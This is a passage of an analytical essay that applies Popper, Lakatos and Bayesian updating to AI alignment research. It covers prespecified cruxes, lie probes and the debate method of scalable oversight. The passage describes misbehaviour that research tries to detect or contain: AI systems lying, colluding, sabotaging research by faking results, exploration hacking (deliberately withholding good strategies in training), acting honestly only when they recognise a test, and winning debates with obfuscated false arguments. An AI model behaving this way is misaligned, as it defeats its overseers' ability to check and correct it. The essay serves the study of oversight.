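severity = P(evidence given hypothesis and background knowledge) ÷ P(evidence given background knowledge alone).

If the evidence has a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis and 0.1 without it, the severity is 9, no matter when the researcher wrote down the hypothesis. Popper expected scientists to be biased towards their own theories and relied on other scientists to criticise them.

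This is a fair reading of the formula, but the result depends on how one describes the evidence. "This specification shows anchoring" may be quite improbable on background knowledge alone, while "at least one of 2,430 specifications shows anchoring" is nearly certain. Critics who don't know how many specifications a researcher tried can't tell which description to use. Popper also wanted people to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation, and a registration is a simple way to record that agreement.

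Statisticians disagree about whether it matters that a developer extended a run of safety trials after seeing a failure. Some hold that identical data are identical evidence, whatever the original plan was. Mayo disagrees because a procedure that allows such extensions is more likely to pass a bad system. Her view seems the better guide for safety testing, since a regulator or developer will apply the procedure to many systems and needs to know how often it passes a bad one.

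Lakatos's approach appears to need preregistration less than Popper's. According to Rubin, a failed replication refutes a theory for Popper, and his followers tend to respond by making tests stricter, including through preregistration. For Lakatos, the failure refutes a particular hypothesis but not the theory behind it. Someone who believes that being a swan causes whiteness can respond to a black swan by proposing that Australia is an exception, and then look for what is different there. A false positive in one study therefore does less damage to a research programme that spans many studies.

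Lakatos gave credit for an exception only if it led to new predictions and some of them came true. A researcher who can easily run thousands of specifications can nearly always find one in which the new prediction seems to succeed. Followers of Lakatos need not worry much about where a hypothesis came from, but they still need to know whether someone picked out the confirming result. On Worrall's account of novelty, they also need to know whether the researchers used that result to build the theory. A registration dated before the experiment is good evidence that they did not.

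## What makes a good prespecified crux

A prespecified crux is a result that two people agree beforehand would change their minds. It has five parts: an observation, a threshold, a date, a judge and a consequence. A registration shows when a researcher made a prediction and how they planned to test it, but without an agreed crux, two people can still disagree about whether the result matters for the agenda.

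The hypothetical claim that lie probes would work on the next generation of models by the end of 2028 already has an observation, a threshold and a date. Adding a judge and a consequence makes it a crux.

| Part | Lie-probe example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Someone runs probes trained on one generation of a company's models on the next generation, without retraining them. |
| Threshold | The probes catch at least 95% of known lies and flag at most 1% of honest answers. |
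| Date | 31 December 2028. |
| Judge | An outside institute, which collects the lies and keeps them from the company until the test. |
| Consequence | A funder who now gives the agenda a 50% chance of success will move to 73% if the probes pass and 22% if they fail. |

The judge needs a way of deciding that does not assume the answer. Kleiner and Hoel (2021) make this point formally in *Falsification and consciousness*. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing the experience it predicts from brain data with the experience they infer from what a person says or does. If a theory defines consciousness as whatever people report, the two can never differ and no experiment can refute it. The lie-probe test would be just as uninformative if the institute used a similar probe to decide which answers were lies.

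### Forecasts, milestones and safety commitments

A forecast gives the probability of an observation but doesn't commit the forecaster to any conclusion from it. Someone could give the lie probes a 30% chance of passing, see them fail, and not change their beliefs about interpretability.

Unlike a milestone, which covers only success, a crux also has to state what failure would mean. If a laboratory announces only the milestone that its probes will reach 95% by 2028, its staff can celebrate if that happens and choose a later date if it doesn't.

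In an if-then safety commitment, a developer promises to take some precaution if a danger appears, such as withholding a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks until certain safeguards are ready. The promise governs what the developer deploys, so the developer could keep it without anyone there changing their mind about a safety method.

### How far a result should move a belief

The figures of 73% and 22% come from two estimates that the funder has to make before the test. Let S stand for "the agenda is sound" and R for "the probes pass". Suppose the funder expects a pass with probability 80% if the agenda is sound and 30% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a pass is

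P(R given S) ÷ P(R given not S) = 0.8 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.7.

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Even odds become 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%. The ratio for a failure is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, which lowers the probability from 50% to 22%. A result that is equally likely whether or not the agenda is sound has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the probability, even if it looks impressive.

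The funder can't choose the two later beliefs separately. The overall chance of a pass is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and 0.55 × 73% + 0.45 × 22% comes back to 50%. The same rule holds for any numbers:

P(S) = P(R) × P(S given R) + P(not R) × P(S given not R).

Today's belief is the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. If the funder starts at 50% and a failure would leave them there, a pass must leave them there too. So a researcher who says that a failure would only show that the probes need more work can't count a pass as support for the agenda, and a critic who would dismiss a pass as an artefact of the test can't count a failure as evidence against the agenda.

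An experiment's success and failure can change confidence in an agenda by different amounts. Someone who gives an ambitious experiment only a 10% chance of success could go from 50% confidence in the agenda to 95% if it works, and fall only to 45% if it doesn't. Researchers can therefore reasonably give little weight to the failure of a long shot. But they should have called it a long shot beforehand, because after a failure they may be tempted to say they never expected much.

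The estimates should also allow for accidents. A sound agenda might fail the test because of a software bug or a poor choice of probe, and the funder's 20% chance of failure has to include all such cases. A defender may think accidents are so common that a sound agenda would pass only half the time. In that case, a failure would lower the probability that the agenda is sound only to 42%, and a pass would raise it only to 63%.

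### Why a result may not bring people together

Suppose an optimist gives an agenda a 60% chance of being sound and a sceptic gives it 20%. Both accept the funder's estimates that a sound agenda has an 80% chance of passing the test and an unsound one has a 30% chance. After a pass, the optimist should move to 80% and the sceptic to 40%, so they are still 40 points apart. After a failure, they should move to 30% and 7%, which narrows the gap to 23 points.

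In this example, the optimist thinks a pass is more likely than the sceptic does. If they agreed on its probability, they could not expect the test to bring them closer, because the averaging rule requires each person's later beliefs to average out to their present one. Suppose both give a pass a 50% chance. A pass would move the optimist to 80% and the sceptic to 30%, and a failure would move them to 40% and 10%. Their present beliefs must then be 60% and 20%, a gap of 40 points. The gap would be 50 points after a pass and 30 after a failure, which still averages 40. People seeking a crux between two camps should therefore look for a result to which the camps assign different probabilities.

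### The search for cruxes on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find such results. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, people with opposing views worked together to study the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) and two experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

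Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs as much as possible. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why their forecasts stayed so far apart.

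One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress went by without one. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of its best cruxes would close the gap between the median pair by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

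It is hard to know how disappointing that is, because the researchers knew of no earlier project that had measured AI questions this way. They had also recruited people who disagreed strongly, and they invited readers to propose better cruxes. But their other findings suggest why near-term results did so little. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, but they differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If two people expect much the same events before 2030, the averaging rule implies that those events can't be expected to bring them much closer.

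Alignment researchers can get stuck in the same way. An optimist and a pessimist about lie probes might agree on how well the probes will work on next year's models and disagree only about superhuman ones. They would do better to look for an intermediate case, such as a much larger model or a new kind of deception, where their predictions differ.

The concerned group's cruxes tended to involve alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' involved lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A strong alignment result might therefore do little to persuade someone who doubts that AI is dangerous. It could still matter to people who accept the danger and are choosing between agendas.

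For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. This is a reasonable crux for one person, since peers may know things that person doesn't, but it is useless for a whole field because everyone could end up waiting for everyone else to change their minds first.

Ambiguous wording also caused difficulties. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report could not tell whether one criterion required copies of an AI to restart each other when someone deactivates one, or required the AI to break into secured private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a human team of engineers. If the judge and the participants read a criterion this differently, they have not agreed on a crux.

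The researchers also did not know how the answers to their questions were related, so they could not say how participants would react to learning several of them at once in 2030. Their companion project, Conditional Trees, uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Each question in the tree assumes particular answers to earlier ones. This structure would suit alignment agendas, because a method's success on today's models may matter only if the method also transfers to later models.

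### A test that rival theorists agreed to

Consciousness researchers had an easier starting point, since two of their leading theories made conflicting predictions that they could test at once. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, which requires the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

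*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cogitate test of the two theories. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on and preregistered the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and what each outcome would mean. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity by three methods, one of which used electrodes already implanted in epilepsy patients.

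The theories differed over what happens while someone keeps looking at a picture. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it disappears. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture lasts.

The main analysis found the two bursts at none of 655 prefrontal electrodes but at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so it could detect them. A further exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than the theory predicted. Integrated information theory passed the agreed test of lasting activity but failed the one on synchronisation, which its supporters had also accepted as critical.

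*What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) describes how the theorists responded at an event in New York that year. Neither Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, nor Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of workspace theory, conceded defeat. Boly said the missing synchronisation might be due to "sampling limitations", and Dehaene suspected that the second burst was missing because participants had let their minds wander.

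Boly has a point. One of the connectivity analyses used only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that this could explain the failure. However, recordings from outside the skull did not show the predicted synchronisation either. Dehaene's explanation is also testable, since it implies that the second burst should appear if participants have to watch for the moment each picture vanishes. But if he had expected mind-wandering to mask the burst, he should have given the burst a low probability even if his theory was true, and seeing it would then have counted less in the theory's favour.

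The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", had warned the project's leaders that this would happen. In his experience, adversaries never change their minds after seeing the results, and "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, is a little more encouraging. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. These are self-reports, however, and few scientists would like to describe themselves as unwilling to change their minds.

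The Cogitate test had most of the parts of a good crux, but the consequence was weak. The researchers had agreed on which results would challenge each theory, and they gave some predictions more weight than others. But they had no formal way to combine the results into an overall judgement, which they say the field urgently needs. They declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a later collaboration's plan to compare theories with a Bayesian scheme that uses predictions registered in advance.

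Both theories also have a mathematical or computational core that the experiment did not directly test. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could keep the core and change their minds about where in the brain it operates. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration, says that if every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, the predictions may concern only peripheral matters. Anyone proposing a crux for an alignment agenda should therefore ask the researchers pursuing it whether a failed prediction would make them doubt the agenda or only replace one of its methods.

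### Cruxes on shared assumptions

The missing evidence in the prefrontal cortex was also a problem for theories outside the contest. Ferrante and colleagues point out that some "higher-order" theories also hold that this region supplies the content of visual experience. An experiment can be more informative if several theories, or several alignment agendas, depend on the assumption it tests.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far alignment techniques share weaknesses. They start from the common hope that developers can combine several imperfect safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance of total failure is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

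Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems colluding with each other. The most widely shared weakness was that a system might generalise dangerously from its alignment training, for example by learning to be honest only in situations like those in training. They judged six techniques vulnerable to this, including debate, weak-to-strong training and a method that alters a model's internal representations. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

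These judgements rest on argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It also contains inconsistencies. They describe deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, but their summary table marks it as free of both. Their closing discussion also implies that altering internal representations is not prone to dangerous generalisation, which contradicts both the table and their detailed analysis of that method.

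An invented example shows why such a shared assumption is worth testing. Suppose five agendas all need alignment training to generalise safely, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each also needs something of its own, which has an independent 40% chance. Each agenda then has a 20% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%.

Ignoring the shared assumption and treating the five agendas as independent would give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An experiment that settled the shared assumption would move the 46% to 92% or zero, while one that settled a single agenda's own requirement would move it only to 50% or 44%.

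Experiments on shared assumptions will seldom be decisive. "Alignment training generalises safely" is too broad to test all at once, so researchers would have to choose particular models and situations, and supporters of each agenda could say that theirs is different. They should have to say so, and explain why, before the test. An agenda that really avoids the assumption becomes more valuable if the assumption fails the test. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour techniques that fail in different ways from the others, even if those techniques fail more often.

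## Scalable oversight judged as a research programme

Debate is the best-known method of scalable oversight, and it has a longer record than most alignment methods, long enough to apply Lakatos's test. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it and listed ways it might fail. Researchers have since tried it on people and on models, found a serious flaw and published repairs.

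### How debate works

1. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other's.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and both are trained to win more often.

After training, the developer can ask for an answer without holding a debate. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater had a reason to bring up what the other left out.

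Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater who keeps training against an equally good opponent should end up telling the truth. The debate can also be short, because the debaters follow a single line of argument. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can check only one number at a time. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can check.

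Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to show how much debate could achieve. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Each extra round of argument lets the same judge settle a larger class of questions.

| Set-up | What decides the answer | Class of problems |
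|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| A model proposes x and the judge checks it | There is an x for which H(q, x) holds | NP |
| A second model replies with an objection y | There is an x for which H(q, x, y) holds whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| The number of rounds can grow with the question | The same pattern, with more alternations | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved this. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

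Two related methods also make a weak judge more capable. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the result and can help with harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, models that predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each generation of these judges helps train a more capable one.

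### The core and its assumptions

All three methods share the core claim that judging can be made easier than doing, so a weak judge can supervise a strong system. Weak-to-strong training doesn't need this claim. As Anthropic describes it, that method trains the stronger model on a faulty signal without correcting it, in the hope that the model will generalise past the faults. The score of 0.97 from Anthropic's automated researchers should therefore be assessed separately from the three methods' results, although both are called "scalable oversight".

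Debate also needs several auxiliary assumptions.

| Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Judges make no systematic errors that debaters can exploit | False claims that people already believe keep winning |
| An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument | Both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can say where |
| Training leads to honest play | Debaters collude, or hold back arguments that would have won |
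| Disputes break down into steps a person can check | True answers that rest on experience or taste keep losing |
| Debaters who know more are a fair substitute for debaters who think better | Debate helps only when the debaters have information the judge lacks |
| Honesty carries over from training to use | Honest debaters give false answers once people rely on them |

In 2018 no AI system could out-think a person on most subjects, so Irving and colleagues substituted a gap in knowledge for a gap in ability. Much of the later evidence depends on this substitution.

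### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, received only a few pixels of each picture. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. In the debates, two debaters with access to the whole picture committed to different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One debater always argued for the right digit. Irving and colleagues counted a win for this honest debater only if it beat all nine possible lies in separate games. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

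Lying was harder when the dishonest debater had to commit to one answer. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, and both chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge, which they would not have if the judge were human.

In an experiment by Parrish and colleagues (2022), writers who had read a long text argued for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it, and human judges who had not read the whole text tried to choose the right answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. Adding counterarguments in a second experiment did not help either.

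Later studies changed the format and got better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate over several rounds before a judge who saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models 76%, up from 60% and 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Predicting this was risky, since many people would expect persuasive AI systems to mislead their judges.

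Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate beat the single adviser on every type of task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on other tasks this second comparison gave mixed results. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) find the same pattern across the whole record: some evidence shows that debate helps when debaters know more than the judge, but this benefit has not so far carried over to cases where the information gap is small or absent. They add that most experiments have used one reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates with little recursion.

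The choice of rival matters here too, because a judge who gets no help is easy to beat when the debaters are quoting from a hidden text. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people alone. A sceptic can also suggest that the judge just believe a model that has read the text. If that model is right 95% of the time, believing it beats a debate that gives 88% accuracy. Supporters can reply that the model might be lying, which is why Michael and colleagues' single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. A fair test would report both comparisons, since a developer doesn't know whether its model is honest.

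The prediction that debate would help human judges failed in 2022, then succeeded in 2023 and 2024 after researchers changed the format. The change added testable content, the prediction that longer exchanges with quotations would produce better results. The prediction that matters most for superhuman systems is that debate will still help when the debaters' only advantage over the judge is better reasoning. That prediction has had no clear success so far.

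### Newer tests of the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models improve. They had language models play an overseer or an opponent in four games and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. With ratings G for the overseer and H for the opponent,

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400)).

They then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, as measured by ratings from a website where people vote on models' answers. They used these lines to estimate how often a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a party game in which players look for a hidden traitor, 10.0% for finding malicious code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt.

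Debate's lead over the other games means little, because a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. The slopes are more encouraging. On a set of questions that people often get wrong, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters had no more success than weaker ones. Engels and colleagues expected the second result, because the debaters oppose each other. They saw a similar pattern on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much. They prompted the models to play these roles without training them to win, and they assumed that the debaters would not collude. Even so, anyone can extend the fitted lines to the next generation of models and check the forecast when it arrives, which most of the earlier experiments don't allow.

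Judges may also respond to how a debater presents an argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a model writes each turn from two plans. One fixes the evidence, the claim under attack and the conclusion, and the other controls the style used to connect them. If a judge's verdict changes when only the style does, the evidence cannot explain the change. The title states the paper's conclusion. Irving and colleagues had listed the problem in 2018, warning that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also suggested remedies, including majority votes, better instructions and training for judges. Each remedy is testable, but if supporters can always propose another after a failure, no failure will count against the assumption about judges.

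### The obfuscated-arguments problem

The most serious setback came from the agenda's own researchers. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a kind of false argument that came up in their experiments with human debaters. Both sides could know the argument was flawed without either being able to find the flaw.

In recursive debate, a debater can win with a lie even when her opponent knows it is a lie. For example, Alice claims that a huge number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test, called Miller–Rabin, that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. The rules require Bob to choose the interval where she is wrong, but he can't, because that would mean finding a factor. If he guesses,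 Alice divides his interval into ten more and he has to guess again, so Alice wins.

For some questions, it is easier to lie than to refute a lie. The assumption that real debaters, with limited computing power, can find the flaw in a false argument therefore failed. The theorem in "AI safety via debate" (2018) still holds, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the flaw.

 

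### Whether the repair added testable content

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offered an early repair. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining how and why every part works.

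Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the short debates and changed Bob's task.

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until a person can judge what is left.

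Alice earns a reward only if she correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the reward grows with the size of his error. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob no longer has to find the false one, because he can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains almost nothing.

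The new protocol works only for arguments that are stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε,

where a small ρ means a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof in ten steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 10, because a single error in a random step gives each step only a 10% chance of being wrong but always ruins the proof. If Alice has no sufficiently stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true.

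The repair therefore excludes some questions, but it also yields new predictions, namely that obfuscated arguments should lose, that honest and stable ones should win, and that developers should be able to tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend giving the debaters different roles and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Researchers can compare these predictions and recommendations with the older protocol.

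The payoff test may take a lot of computation. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of decomposition. With ρ = 2 and d = 2 that is 1/8, but with ρ = 4 and d = 5 it is 1/4,096. Suppose, for illustration, that the payoff from a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5. Estimating an average of that size with a standard error half as large would then take 64 debates in the first case and about 17 million in the second. Going from five subclaims per step to ten also multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by 65,536, though a trained model might need far less computation than the bound.

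The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected. Mathematical claims like these can be proved wrong without any experiment, which is to the agenda's credit. But the paper contains only proofs and advice for experimenters, with no experiments of its own. In Lakatos's terms, the repair is theoretical progress that still needs an empirical success.

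### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, all of them affiliated with the UK's AI Security Institute, asked what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. The developer has to defend four claims:

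- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well is wrong in only a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
- So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim needs evidence that the agent is not deliberately avoiding good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call this behaviour exploration hacking, and they don't yet know how to get evidence that it is absent. The second claim needs stable arguments, human judges without serious systematic errors, and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of stability blank.

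The fourth claim depends on how many errors occur in a single run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, that 1% are bad, and that sabotage takes 30 bad actions in one run. An average run has ten, so sabotage would be very unlikely if errors were independent. But an agent that bunched its errors could keep to the same 1% average over 100 runs and still make 30 errors in one of them. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error could be as harmful as possible, so a real safety case would have to limit the errors in each run as well as the average.

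The sketch concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques. It is still the clearest statement of what would defeat the agenda, because it ties possible objections to particular claims. A critic can dispute the claims about exploration hacking or human bias without having to show that oversight is impossible.

### Ngo's charge

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo instead writes that, whatever the merits of debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, their proposers' engineering work was immediately "decoupled" from the theory. They trained language models with human feedback, which he thinks looked much like the work of someone trying only to make AI more capable. They justified it as a first step towards the next thing in scalable oversight, but "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". He expects most current work on oversight to produce useful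 training data for today's models, but not a way to supervise much more capable ones.

The best reply is that the theory could not be tested without this engineering. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that language models were too weak for debates in ordinary language, and they planned to train models of human judgement because human time is expensive. Ngo himself reports that Dario Amodei, Irving's co-author, said in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. The experiments by Khan, Kenton and their colleagues needed such models, and the prover-estimator protocol is in some sense a next step.

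This reply explains why the engineering was useful, but doesn't make it evidence for the core. Having people rate a model's answers directly corresponds to the NP line of the 2018 table, where one model proposes and the judge checks. Debate exists because its inventors thought direct rating would not be enough. Improving a chatbot with human ratings therefore doesn't test whether a second model's objections would help a judge who can no longer check the answers. Ngo is right that such successes should not count for scalable oversight, though he understates the work that did test it.

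### Progressive or degenerating

Supporters can point out that Irving and colleagues stated their central claim and its likely weaknesses at the start. Researchers within the agenda then found and published its worst problem, and the repairs led to new theorems whose conditions others can check. The surprising prediction that more persuasive debaters would make judges more accurate was also confirmed.

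Critics can answer that after eight years the clear successes come from debates in which one side holds a hidden text. The agenda was meant for systems that think better than their judges, and results in that setting are mixed or close to chance. Meanwhile, the theorists have been solving a problem that their own protocol created, much as Lakatos complained Carnap's followers did. Nobody has shown that their repair works on a trained model, so it may only elaborate on what the agenda promised.

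The critics are right about the experiments, but "degenerating" is too strong for the agenda as a whole, because its latest version makes predictions that have not yet failed. The theory is progressing, but the evidence lags behind it. If the next few years produce only more theorems and more reading-comprehension tests with hidden texts, it will be fair to call the agenda degenerating.

### Three possible cruxes

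The cruxes below are illustrations with invented thresholds. Each one starts with a funder who gives the agenda a 50% chance of being sound.

| Part | Hidden flaws | Equal information | Misled judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Models train under the old recursive protocol and the prover-estimator protocol on claims about large numbers | A weaker model judges debates between stronger ones on new science problems, and all see the same material | People judge trained debaters on questions that most people get wrong |
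| Threshold | False claims win at least 40% of debates under the old rules and at most 10% under the new, while true claims still win 80% | Debate closes half the gap between the judge's accuracy alone and the debaters' own, and beats a single adviser by 5 points | Judges are right at least 75% of the time, and further training of the debaters doesn't lower this |
| Date | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
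| Judge | Mathematicians who keep the factors secret | An institute that holds unpublished answers | Psychologists with no stake in debate |
| Consequence | 58% after a pass, 38% after a failure | 75% after a pass, 33% after a failure | 68% after a pass, 28% after a failure |

The funder expects a sound agenda to pass the test on hidden flaws 70% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time, so the result changes the funder's view only a little. A supporter might reject this crux because a failure could come from a poor training method. A critic might reject it because arithmetic divides into exact steps, unlike most human questions, so a pass would be weak evidence about the questions for which developers need debate.

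For the test with equal information, the estimates are 60% and 20%. Supporters may object that today's models differ too little in ability for debate to show its value, or that a weak model is a poor substitute for a human judge. They would need to say how large a gap in ability would make them accept the result. Critics may say that science problems have agreed answers, while a superhuman system's research plans may not. They may also say that a model could debate honestly whenever it recognises a test.

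The estimates for misled judges are 75% and 35%. Supporters should choose the judges' training and instructions themselves before the test begins, so that they can't later blame a failure on poor preparation. A critic might doubt that 75% is good enough, since a debater who can fool a judge on one question in four will learn which questions those are. A critic who objects to the threshold for this reason can propose a higher one.

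## Interpretability judged as a research programme

Interpretability is a good case for Lakatos's test because its researchers have run far more experiments than supporters of debate have, and one leading group cut back its main line of work after a prediction failed. But the term covers at least two aims, and the evidence is much worse for one than for the other.

Interpretability's ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a whole network into parts that people can understand, so that a developer could check everything the model represents and confirm that none of it is dangerous. Its modest aim is to understand enough of the network to do something useful, such as catching the model in a lie.

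### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's activations, are the obvious parts to study, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

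A layer with only two neurons can represent three concepts this way. Their directions could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. We read a concept by multiplying its direction by the activations, number by number, and adding the results. If only the first concept is active, the activations are (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are active together, the reading for each is only 0.5, and if all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with most concepts.

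A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap.

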